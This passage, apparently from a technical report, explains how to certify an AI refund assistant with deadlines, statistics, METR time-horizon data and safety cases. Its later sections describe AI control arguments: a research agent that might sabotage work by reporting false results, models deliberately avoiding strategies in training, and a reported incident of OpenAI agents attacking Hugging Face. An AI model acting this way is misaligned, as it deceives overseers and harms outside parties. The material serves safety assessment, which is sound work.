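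They also propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot from exploring, it is more likely to let a mentor choose the next actions. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it asks for help tends to zero. In a simple simulated environment with a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee is an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, so a shop couldn't deploy it as it stands.

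A refund assistant could still use this idea by passing unfamiliar cases to staff and learning from how they handle them. The shop's goal would then be an assistant that eventually does at least as well as its staff, which is a weaker goal than closing every case. The shop would also have to trust its staff not to make the irreversible mistakes themselves.

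## Measuring completion and setting a deadline

Every useful proof of completion so far has needed a progress assumption, such as a minimum chance of success per attempt. Without a deadline, a certifier can't replace that assumption with tests that run the assistant many times to see whether it finishes.

### Why tests cannot certify eventual success

Two hypothetical assistants are each in a retry loop. At each step, the slow assistant has a one in a billion chance of leaving the loop and closing the case, while the stuck assistant never leaves. Given unlimited time, the slow assistant finishes with probability one and the stuck assistant with probability zero.

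Suppose the shop gives each of them 58,400 sessions of 50 calls, the number the safety certificate required. Over those roughly 2.9 million steps, the slow assistant has about a 0.3% chance of leaving the loop even once. If it never leaves, the two records are identical, and no analysis can tell them apart. The shop could run a longer test, but for any test there is an even slower assistant that would almost certainly produce the same record as the stuck one.

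The same test works well for a promise with a deadline. The slow assistant closes a case within 50 calls in about one of every 20 million sessions, and the stuck assistant never does. A certifier who reports "almost never" is right about both. A tiny change in the chance per step barely affects what happens within 50 steps, but it can change the chance of eventual success from zero to one.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved a related theorem about agents that learn by trial and error. The agent's goal is a formula in temporal logic. The agent tries actions in an environment whose probabilities it doesn't know, then settles on a policy, a rule for choosing actions. They consider a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's chance of meeting the goal is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.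 The number of trials may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities. They proved that such a guarantee is possible if and only if the goal is *finitary*, meaning that for some fixed $H$, the first $H$ steps of any run determine whether it meets the goal.

Their argument for "eventually reach the exit" uses two environments, each with a red button and a blue button. In one environment, each press of the red button opens the exit with probability $p$, and each press of the blue button drops the agent into a dead end with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing happens. The other environment is the same with the colours swapped. An agent that knew the right colour could press that button until the exit opened, and would succeed with probability one. But until something happens, the agent can only guess the colour. The chance that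 nothing happens in $N$ presses is $(1-p)^N$, and the guarantee therefore requires

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, this is about $2.3/p$ presses, or 2.3 billion if $p$ is one in a billion. Since the agent doesn't know $p$, no fixed number of presses is enough. Yang, Littman and Carbin ran existing learning algorithms in this environment and found that they needed more trials as $p$ fell.

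The theorem also rules out the guarantee for "never enter the dead end", because an agent that keeps pressing the wrong button is certain to end up there. "Never enter the dead end within 50 steps" and "reach the exit within 50 steps" are both finitary, so an agent can learn either one with a guarantee. Whether an agent can learn a goal with a guarantee therefore depends on the goal's horizon, not on whether it is a safety or liveness property.

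The theorem is about learning a policy, whereas a certifier audits an assistant whose policy is already fixed, so it doesn't prove that audits of eventual success are impossible. The retry loop shows that certifiers face a similar problem, but a certifier may know something about the system that the learner in the theorem can't assume.

Another option is to change the goal. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an agent can learn a goal with a guarantee if any two runs that start the same way for long enough get almost the same score. For example, the shop could give a case closed at call $t$ a score of $0.99^t$, and a case that never closes a score of zero. Nothing that happens after 1,000 calls can change the score by more than 0.0001. This avoids a sharp deadline, but customers would find an average score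 harder to understand than "within ten minutes".

### When the smallest probability is known

*Statistical model checking* samples runs of a system to estimate the probability that it satisfies a formula. If the formula has a time limit, the tester can stop every run at the limit and needs no other information about the system. Without a limit, the tester has to decide when to give up on an unfinished run.

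Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, solve this for a system with finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The tester must know a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the probability of every possible move. Suppose a run keeps moving between two states. If one of them has an exit, the run has at least a $p_{\min}$ chance of taking it on each visit to that state, so the chance of missing it on $k$ visits is at most $(1-p_{\min})^k$. With $p_{\min} = 0.01$, this is below 1% after 500 visits to each state, and the tester can count the run as permanently stuck.

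A run may look stuck in several places before it really is, so the method requires more visits each time it finds a new set of states that might be a trap. The number of visits needed to judge any one set doesn't depend on how many states the system has. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) uses a similar threshold for systems in which someone also chooses actions. There, the tester must see every action in the suspected trap at least $\ln\delta/\ln(1-p_{\min})$ times, or 459 times for $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and a 1% chance of error.

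This method would settle whether the retry loop has an exit if the shop knew that any exit had at least a 1% chance per step. If the minimum were one in a billion, the tester would need about 4.6 billion visits. Nobody knows a useful minimum for a language model, because it gives some outputs extremely small probabilities. Each failed attempt also makes the conversation longer, so the assistant may never return to the same state. The method is better suited to a small model of the surrounding software, such as a payment service with known failure rates. For the whole assistant, the shop should promise completion by a deadline.

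### Estimating success by the deadline

Suppose that in 90 of 100 test sessions, the assistant closes the case correctly within 50 calls and ten minutes. The certificate needs a lower 95% limit on the success rate $p$, which the Clopper–Pearson method gives:

$$\sum_{k=90}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{100-k} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx 0.836$$

This record therefore supports a promise of 83.6%, not the 90% in the example certificate. To support 90%, the shop would need at least 96 successes in 100 sessions, or about 916 in 1,000. The larger test is less likely to fail a good assistant. One with a real success rate of 95% would pass the 100-session test only 44% of the time, but would almost always pass the 1,000-session test.

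Even 1,000 sessions is far fewer than the safety test needed, because the completion promise allows one failure in ten and the safety promise allows about one in 20,000. The limit still requires independent sessions and a transport assumption, in this case that the assistant completes tasks at least as often in deployment as in tests. That assumption would be false if the tests used simulated customers who always reply at once.

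#### Sessions that stop early

Some test sessions stop before the deadline for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as a power cut. Statisticians call these observations *censored*. The shop knows that the case was open when the session stopped, but not whether it would have closed in time.

Suppose a power cut stops 10 of 100 sessions after their 20th call. The shop can still estimate a completion curve, which gives the share of cases closed by each number of calls:

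| Calls | Sessions running at the start | Cases closed | Sessions cut off at the end | Estimated share closed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| 11–20 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 70% |
| 21–30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 85% |
| 31–50 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 92.5% |

The last column comes from the *Kaplan–Meier* formula. If $n_i$ sessions are running at the start of period $i$ and $d_i$ of them close their case during it, the estimated share still open is

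$$\hat{S} = \prod_i \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right) = 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.075$$

Dropping the ten censored sessions would give 85 closed cases out of 90, or 94.4%. This is too high, because the power cut affected only sessions that were already slow. Counting the ten censored sessions as failures would give 85%.

The formula assumes that the censored sessions would have gone as well as those that continued. If staff stop sessions that look hopeless, this assumption is false and the estimate is too high. For a certificate, the safest choice is to count every censored session as a failure, which requires no assumption about how those sessions would have ended.

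A case counts as a failure, rather than as censored, if it is still open at the 50th call, wrongly closed or handed to staff. Censoring wrong closings and handovers would assume that the assistant might still have closed those cases correctly.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) fit a Markov chain to an agent's logs so that an operator can predict how often the agent will succeed under untested step limits. Censored runs contribute only the steps before they stopped. The model assumes that every run eventually ends in success or failure, so its predictions are not evidence that runs end.

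A good match to the completion curve is also weak evidence for such a model. Tran-Truong and Le simulated 15 sets of runs in which the next step depended on the last two steps, but their model uses only the last one. Comparing completion times didn't detect the error in any set, while a separate test for longer memory detected it in all 15. Their evaluation used controlled data, and they leave testing on full logs from agent benchmarks to future work.

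### How success falls with task length

A shop that has tested simple refunds may want to know how the assistant would handle longer cases. Much of the public evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on software tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) recorded how long each task takes a skilled person and estimated each agent's 50% *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon is in human time, so an agent with a one-hour horizon may itself take much more or less than an hour. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, and there wasn't enough data to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

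*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple explanation, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a task would take a human. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon, compared with a predicted ratio of about a third. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

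In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew this explanation after a new analysis of METR's data. It used the Weibull curve $S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$, in which $s$ sets the time scale and the failure rate is constant if $k = 1$, falls if $k < 1$ and rises if $k > 1$. The estimates of $k$ were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The two values of $k$ give very different predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours:

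| Success rate required | Longest task if $k = 1$ | Longest task if $k = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain, which is a problem for anyone who wants to certify high success rates by extending a curve.

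Even if the success curve were known exactly, it wouldn't show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% chance of failure per hour and the other half have a 50% chance, and these chances never change. The average success rate is 70% for one-hour tasks, 53% for two-hour tasks and 43% for three-hour tasks. The apparent risk of failure falls from 30% in the first hour to 19% in the third because the successes on longer tasks come mostly from the easier half.

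Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem affects METR's curves in general, and proposes getting around it by running the same task repeatedly. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on tasks twice as long. The tasks on which one run has that same chance are more than twice as long if the failure rate falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

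In METR's data, Zhao found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. For the five leading models in an older release, comparing runs from different batches pointed to a rising rate. In a newer release, nine of the ten leading models showed a clear rise in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The results also depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including that a long task behaves like a short one that simply continues. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics. The question is still open, so a shop should test cases as long as the ones it will promise to close.

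METR's newer measurements also have limits. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks, the results generally fell within the earlier margins of error. But Nguyen and Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) point out that 29% of the 228 human times were expert estimates, used because METR had no valid measurement. They also found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI agents than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

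The longest time horizons are the least certain. The last model on METR's plot, which ended in May 2026, was Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 16 hours or more. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. These measurements cover only software tasks with automatic scoring. A refund, by contrast, may take a person five minutes and still fail because the customer can't find the order number.

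### Repeated runs of the same case

As with the theorem prover Baldur, an average success rate doesn't show whether the assistant is reliable on any particular case. Researchers measure this with *pass^k*, the chance that all $k$ runs of the same task succeed. Suppose an assistant succeeds on 72% of first attempts, a figure that Tran-Truong and Le use for a hypothetical refund agent. There are two extreme possibilities:

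| | Every case has a 72% chance | 72% of cases always succeed, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 72% | 72% |
| Five runs all succeed | 19% | 72% |
| At least one of five runs succeeds | 99.8% | 72% |

Tran-Truong and Le prove that differences between cases can only raise the chance that all runs succeed and lower the chance that at least one does, compared with independent runs at the average success rate.

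METR's data show a good deal of this. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run ended the same way, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. In another analysis that Zhao cites, the 50% horizon for four successes out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for a single run. Under Zhao's model, a constant failure rate within each task would make it four times shorter.

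The shop should therefore run each test case several times and measure success within the number of retries it will allow, because an estimate based on the first-attempt success rate is likely to be too high.

### Choosing the deadline

A later deadline raises the chance of a violation as well as the chance of success, so the shop has to weigh one against the other. Suppose each attempt closes the case correctly with probability $s = 0.3$ and breaks a rule with probability $v = 0.01$, for example by paying the wrong amount to a customer who has passed the identity check. Either result ends the session. Otherwise, with probability 0.69, the assistant tries again. After at most $n$ attempts,

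$$P(\text{safe success}) = \frac{s}{s+v}\left(1-(1-s-v)^n\right), \qquad P(\text{violation}) = \frac{v}{s+v}\left(1-(1-s-v)^n\right)$$

| Limit on attempts | Safe success | Violation | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.6% | 2.7% | 15.6% |
| 10 | 94.4% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| None | 96.8% | 3.2% | 0% |

To reach the 90% completion rate in the certificate, the shop needs to allow eight attempts, or 40 calls if each attempt takes five. No deadline would raise the completion rate to 97%.

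The deadline also can't make this assistant safe enough for a month of use. Even with one attempt per session, 1,000 sessions would produce about ten violations. With eight attempts allowed, the risk per attempt would have to be about one in 60,000 to keep the chance of any violation in the month to at most 5%. To achieve that, the shop would have to block wrong payments in the wrapper, as it does for unverified refunds.

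With constant probabilities, every attempt brings 30 safe successes for each violation. If the shop considers that a good trade, it has no reason to stop apart from cost and delay. If not, it shouldn't allow even one attempt. The number of attempts affects this trade only if later attempts differ from earlier ones, for instance because the conversation has become confused or the customer has become impatient. The 4/δ theorem assumes that such changes don't happen. Here are two ways in which they might:

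| | 5 attempts: success / violation | 10 attempts: success / violation | No limit: success / violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chances | 81.6% / 2.7% | 94.4% / 3.1% | 96.8% / 3.2% |
| Risk of violation rises by one percentage point per attempt | 80.4% / 6.1% | 90.3% / 8.4% | 91.2% / 8.8% |
| Chance of success falls by a fifth per attempt | 67.1% / 3.0% | 75.6% / 4.2% | 78.6% / 21.4% |

If later attempts are riskier, each one closes fewer extra cases per violation. The ratio is 7.5 for the fourth attempt and 6 for the fifth, so a shop willing to accept one violation for every seven extra closed cases should stop after four attempts.

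Lacking a deadline is most harmful when later attempts are less likely to succeed. The risk per attempt is still 1%, but sessions last so long that more than a fifth of them end in a violation. The same problem arises when a case can't be closed. If the order record is missing and the assistant keeps trying, with a 1% risk each time, it will eventually break a rule with probability one. A deadline prevents this because the case then goes to staff.

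A falling success rate can mean that the assistant gets worse as it goes on, or that the easy cases have closed and only hard ones remain. The shop can tell which by restarting some of the failed cases in a fresh session. If they succeed about as often as new cases, the assistant was probably repeating its own mistakes, and an automatic restart might help. If they keep failing, the shop should hand such cases to staff sooner.

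These chances are hard to measure for late attempts because few sessions get that far. With the constant chances above, only about 35 of 1,000 sessions would reach a tenth attempt. Even if none of them broke a rule on it, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk at that attempt would still be about 8%. A shop that can't afford more tests should set the deadline where it still has plenty of data. It should then fix that deadline and run new sessions for the certificate, since judging the assistant on the same sessions used to pick the best-looking deadline would make it seem better than it is.

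## Combining the evidence in a safety argument

By this stage, the shop could have a proof about its wrapper, many clean test sessions and a measured success rate for a fixed deadline. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the wrapper, and the tests used simulated customers. The certificate is about real customers next month, so someone has to explain why the proof and tests are good evidence about them. Safety engineers call a structured written argument for this a *safety case*.

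The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) links their spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. After those accidents, critics objected that fixed rules didn't make companies examine their own systems thoroughly. Companies and regulators now use safety cases to decide whether to build, buy, license or deploy a system.

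### Claims, evidence and doubts

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a strict form of safety case called Assurance 2.0. The certifier starts with a top claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Every step should be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are.

A *side-claim* states what has to hold for a step to work. If the shop argues that no unverified refund can go out through the wrapper or through the program its staff use, the side-claim is that there is no other way to pay a refund. A *defeater* is a specific doubt about a claim, a step or a piece of evidence. Before the case is finished, the certifier must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

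Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what the evidence measures from the useful claim drawn from it. "The verifier accepted the proof" is a measured claim, and "the wrapper never pays an unverified customer" is a useful one. To get from the first to the second, the certifier has to defend the proof's assumptions. Similarly, "no failures in 58,400 simulated sessions" supports a claim about real sessions only under the transport assumption. Tests and proofs can't justify these assumptions, so the certifier also needs a safety case.

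### A case for bounded-time safety

Suppose the shop's staff pay refunds through a separate program that the wrapper proof doesn't cover. When the assistant hands over a case, it writes a note, and the staff program pays only if the note records a successful identity check. If the assistant wrongly writes that the customer passed, an unverified refund can go out. The payment log assigns this refund to the assistant's session, so it counts as a bad state. A short safety case could look like this:

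| | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The chance of any unverified refund in 1,000 sessions or 30 days is at most 0.6% | Claims 1 to 4 |
| 1 | Refunds can go out only through the wrapper or the staff program | An audit of every program that holds payment credentials |
| 2 | The wrapper never pays an unverified refund if its assumptions hold | The invariant proof |
| 3 | The chance that claim 1 or a wrapper assumption fails during the period is at most 0.1% | Judgement, after a code review and direct tests of the wrapper |
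| 4 | The chance of an unverified refund through the staff program is at most 0.5% | 598,000 test sessions without a false note |

Claim 3 is a judgement because the wrapper proof takes its assumptions, such as a correct compiler, on trust, and nobody has a long record of similar wrappers from which to calculate how often those assumptions fail. Claim 4 rests partly on a calculation, but also on the judgement that test sessions produce false notes at least as often as real sessions do.

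The figure of 598,000 sessions comes from the same formula as the earlier table of clean test sessions. At 100 simulated conversations every ten minutes, they would take about six weeks. Once the case is written down, the shop can see an easier option, which is to have the wrapper fill in the identity line of the note from its own flag. The assistant could then no longer write a false identity line, and the shop could extend the proof to cover the note. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this kind of argument stronger in general than a statistical one. Their example is the fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb. Showing that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material is more convincing than calculating that an explosion is very unlikely.

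### Adding the risks

Suppose the shop keeps the staff program as it is. Let $W$ be the event that claim 1 or one of the wrapper's assumptions fails during the period, and $N$ the event that an unverified refund goes out through the staff program. If neither happens, no unverified refund goes out at all. Therefore

$$P(\text{bad}) \;\le\; P(W \cup N) \;\le\; P(W) + P(N) \;\le\; 0.1\% + 0.5\% = 0.6\%$$

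The step from $P(W \cup N)$ to the sum is the *union bound*, used earlier to add up the risks of separate sessions. It holds however the events are related. Both figures must cover the same period. The 0.1% already covers the whole month, so the certifier shouldn't multiply it by 1,000 sessions. For example, a leaked payment password is one event that exposes every later session.

Either $W$ or $N$ alone is enough to cause an unverified refund, so it would be wrong to multiply the two risks. Their product, 0.0005%, is the chance that both happen if they are independent, and it is 1,200 times smaller than the union bound of 0.6%. The certifier could instead multiply the chances that each part works, $0.999 \times 0.995$, which leaves a risk of 0.5995%. This is almost the same as the union bound, but the calculation assumes independence and the union bound does not.

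Multiplying risks makes more sense when two barriers must both fail for harm to occur. Suppose the payment service, like the wrapper, refuses refunds to unverified customers, and each fails in 1% of months. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail in 0.01% of months. But if both rely on the same customer database, and errors in that database cause all the failures, they fail together in 1% of months. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against assuming independence. They expect a second, differently built component to make a system safer, but say it is very difficult to show by how much.

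#### Keeping confidence separate from risk

The 95% confidence applies only to the 0.5% from the tests. The 0.1% has no confidence level, because it didn't come from a sample. The certifier can say that if claim 3 is right and the tests resemble real use, the risk is at most 0.6%, with 95% confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby note that 95% confidence can be read as an expectation of being wrong one time in twenty. A cautious reader who wants a single number might use that reading and also assume that an unverified refund is certain whenever the tested limit is wrong. The total is then roughly 0.1% + 0.5% + 5%, or 5.6%, which exceeds the 5% that the example certificate allows.

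That total is far too pessimistic if the only worry is that the shop was lucky in its tests. The same clean record gives a limit of about 1.15% at 99.9% confidence, so the risk is probably small even if the shop was very lucky. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a "chain of confidence", a method of estimating how wrong an estimate might be, and then how wrong that second estimate might be. But the 99.9% limit doesn't help if real customers differ from simulated ones, because it comes from the same simulated sessions.

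The certifier can also check how large the judged part could be before the total exceeded the allowed 5%. The tests contribute 0.5%, so the limit is 4.5%. For the certificate, the certifier therefore only has to defend the claim that the wrapper's assumptions have less than about a one in 22 chance of failing in a month, which is much easier to believe than one in 1,000. A shop that wanted to advertise the 0.6% figure would have to defend the one in 1,000 claim.

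### A case for completion by the deadline

The second case concerns the promise to close cases within 50 calls and ten minutes:

| | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top | A case has at least a 90% chance of closing correctly by the deadline, if the customer replies and the order database responds | Claims 1 to 4 |
| 1 | Every session ends by the deadline | The wrapper's call counter and time-out |
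| 2 | The tests counted only correct closings | The payment log, compared with known answers |
| 3 | The assistant closes at least 90% of cases like the test cases | 916 successes in 1,000 sessions, with 95% confidence |
| 4 | Real cases are on average no harder than the test cases | Judgement, after a comparison with past cases |

Here the judgement is in claim 4, and the argument depends on it more than the safety case depends on its own judgements. Claim 2 of the safety case would still hold if the customers changed completely, but the completion rate might not.

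The certifier can quantify part of this doubt. Suppose up to 4% of real cases are of types missing from the tests, and the certifier assumes the assistant fails all of them. The supported completion rate then falls from 90% to $0.96 \times 90\%$, or 86.4%. To keep the promise of 90%, the tests would have to support a completion rate of 93.75% on the types they cover.

The shop needs both cases to cover the same version of the assistant. If a programmer makes the wrapper stricter after the completion tests, the safety case may get stronger while the 916 successes stop being evidence about the current system.

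### Contracts between layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general way to combine guarantees. Under an *assume-guarantee contract*, a component delivers a guarantee $\Gamma$ with some probability $p$ if its surroundings satisfy an assumption $A$. Designers can chain these contracts so that each component's guarantee supplies the next one's assumption.

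The position paper describes three layers. In its example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring them water if they need it.

| Layer | When it acts | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot looks at its surroundings | The plan matches the request, the rules and the user's authority | It rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on |
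| Operational | After the robot has sensed its surroundings | The situation is one in which the robot may act | It blocks the visit to room 15 during a clinical procedure |
| Functional | While the robot moves | The movement stays within physical limits | It stops the robot when a resident enters the corridor |

If $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$ are the chances that the three layers deliver their guarantees, the union bound gives

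$$P(\text{safe}) \;\ge\; p_U + p_O + p_F - 2$$

With illustrative values of 95%, 90% and 92%, the failure chances add up to 23%, so the robot is safe with a probability of at least 77%. Multiplying the three values would give 78.7%, but only if the layers fail independently. There is also an exact formula:

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \cdot p_{O|U} \cdot p_{F|OU}$$

Here $p_{O|U}$ is the chance that the operational layer works given that the user layer has worked, and $p_{F|OU}$ is the chance that the functional layer works given that the other two have. If the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, these conditional chances may be higher than $p_O$ and $p_F$. If the conditional chances are 94% and 96%, the result is 85.7%.

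Another of the paper's formulas starts with the first bound and adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. A certifier shouldn't use it, because it gives an upper limit on safety, although Bensalem and colleagues present it as a lower limit. The formula subtracts the probability that all three layers fail at once three times and then adds it back three times, so it doesn't count that event as a failure. In their example, the formula gives 83.0%, while an exact calculation from the same inputs gives 82.6%. The example's numbers are also inconsistent, because the 82.6% and the 85.7% are supposed to be the same probability.

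#### Whether three layers are required

Bensalem and colleagues argue that a design needs at least three separately certified stages because the necessary facts become available at different times. The system must check authority before it acts, because many actions are irreversible. It can't check its surroundings before observing them, or a movement before the movement begins. They consider each way of merging two stages and conclude that the merged design either leaves something unchecked or contains the separate stages in hidden form.

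The conclusion follows from the requirements, but the requirements already specify three kinds of check at three different times. A single program that performed all three in order would count as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries. So the argument shows that the checks must happen in stages, not that they need three separate components. The refund assistant has no movement to control, and one wrapper can read the identity result and the refund rule at the moment of payment. Separate components may still be worthwhile because they are easier to audit one at a time.

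#### The missing probabilities

The larger problem is that the probabilities in the formulas are hard to estimate. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that none of them is "analytically available for LLM agents", and they describe three obstacles. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, so a certifier can't treat the steps as independent samples. Uncertainty about each layer adds to the uncertainty about the whole system. And if several layers use the same language model, they can all fail together when that model misinterprets something. Bensalem and colleagues therefore call their formulas "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates".

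The refund case avoids some of this by counting whole sessions instead of steps. Sessions can be independent of each other even though the steps within them aren't, and the union bound holds however failures are related. But counting sessions only gives a figure for the outcome of a session, and the exact formula needs a separate figure for each layer. The contracts also cover only safety, and Bensalem and colleagues point out that a layer could meet its contract by blocking every action.

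### How published safety cases limit themselves in time

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case for advanced AI as an argument that the chance of a catastrophe during a *deployment window* is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. A catastrophe could mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The window is the period in which the system operates, and extending it requires a new assessment. This is bounded-time safety with an allowed risk, like the shop's 30-day promise. The length of the window matters when comparing such figures, since twelve monthly windows at 0.1% each allow a total risk of up to 1.2% a year.

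The method has six steps. The developer defines the system and where it will operate, lists unacceptable outcomes, justifies assumptions about the setting, divides the system into parts, assesses each part alone, and then assesses how the parts could cause harm together. The developer can make four kinds of argument: that the AI is unable to cause the harm, that controls stop it, that it can be trusted not to, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. The refund wrapper supports an argument from control. An argument from trust is harder to make for a whole window, because the developer must show that good behaviour in tests will continue under new conditions and on inputs too rare to appear in the tests.

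#### Many small errors or one catastrophe

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a different kind of limit, on an AI agent's error rate. The agent does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. In training, two AI systems would argue about the answer to a question and a human would judge the debate, which should reward honesty. Training would continue during deployment. The sketch claims that the agent has become good at debate, that this makes it mostly honest, that its error rate will stay below some $\varepsilon$ during deployment, and that errors at this rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

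The last claim requires a *low-stakes* setting, in which a few errors do little damage. Suppose one decision can cost at most $\rho$, and $k$ is the delay before retraining corrects the system. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over $T$ decisions, compared with a system that always does what its developers intend, is at most proportional to

$$\rho\, k\, \sqrt{T}$$

A hundred times as many decisions would therefore raise this limit only tenfold. The total loss can grow forever, but the limit on the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. A shop could accept such a guarantee for refunds that are sometimes €5 too high, but not for an action that might publish every customer's details, because $\rho$ would be enormous and the harm could happen before any retraining. In such a *high-stakes* setting, the developer has to rule out the single worst action, and a low average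 error rate isn't enough.

Buhl and colleagues also limit the time available for a series of coordinated errors. One copy of the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a report. The developers then reset the data centre. The reset works like the end of a refund session, although it doesn't remove anything harmful in the report. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. One obstacle is that nobody knows how to guarantee that a model isn't deliberately avoiding strategies during training to keep training from reinforcing them.

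#### OpenAI's guidelines

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The post calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is difficult. Its initial guidelines for safety cases would not certify a refund assistant because, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes, they cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

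By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees and wider release. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage, so each approval covers a limited setting. According to the post, a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face showed why isolation alone isn't enough for very capable models. One incident doesn't give a failure rate, but it is good reason to question any judgement that a barrier has only a 0.1% chance of failing. OpenAI now relies on several layers of protection. How much this reduces the risk depends on how often the layers fail together, as with the wrapper and the payment service.

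### Criticism from safety engineers

Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in this kind of work, because people who want to deploy a system tend to look for evidence that it is safe. Defeaters are one remedy. Another is a *counter-case*, in which someone argues that the system is unsafe. They also recommend asking how well the evidence fits the opposite claim. Suppose the shop claims that its risk is one in 200,000 per session, and a critic thinks it is ten times higher. The chance of seeing 3,000 clean sessions is 98.5% if the shop is right and 86% if the critic is right, so such a record gives little reason to prefer the shop's claim.

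Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators review a counter-case, or "risk case", alongside each safety case, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a second team looking for faults would be useless. For a refund assistant, a few days of such work would cost little.

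Unstated assumptions are harder to deal with. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its specification. Software-related crashes came from wrong or missing requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers hadn't dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor. The shop could make a similar mistake by proving that its wrapper enforces the refund rule but forgetting that the assistant can also issue vouchers. The usual remedy is *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm in its surroundings, which should come before anyone writes the rule. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the proposal for guaranteed safe AI leaves out hazard analysis and covers only three of the eight steps of traditional safety engineering.

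Both groups also complain about weak links between evidence and claims. Feakins and colleagues found a published template that links evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, with no argument in between. Bloomfield and Rushby add that random testing and attempts to provoke failures give very low confidence for critical systems, because nobody has a good theory for predicting behaviour in use from test results. The transport assumption in the refund cases has the same weakness. A certifier can state it as a separate claim and list the doubts about it, as in claim 4 of the completion case, but this doesn't make it true.

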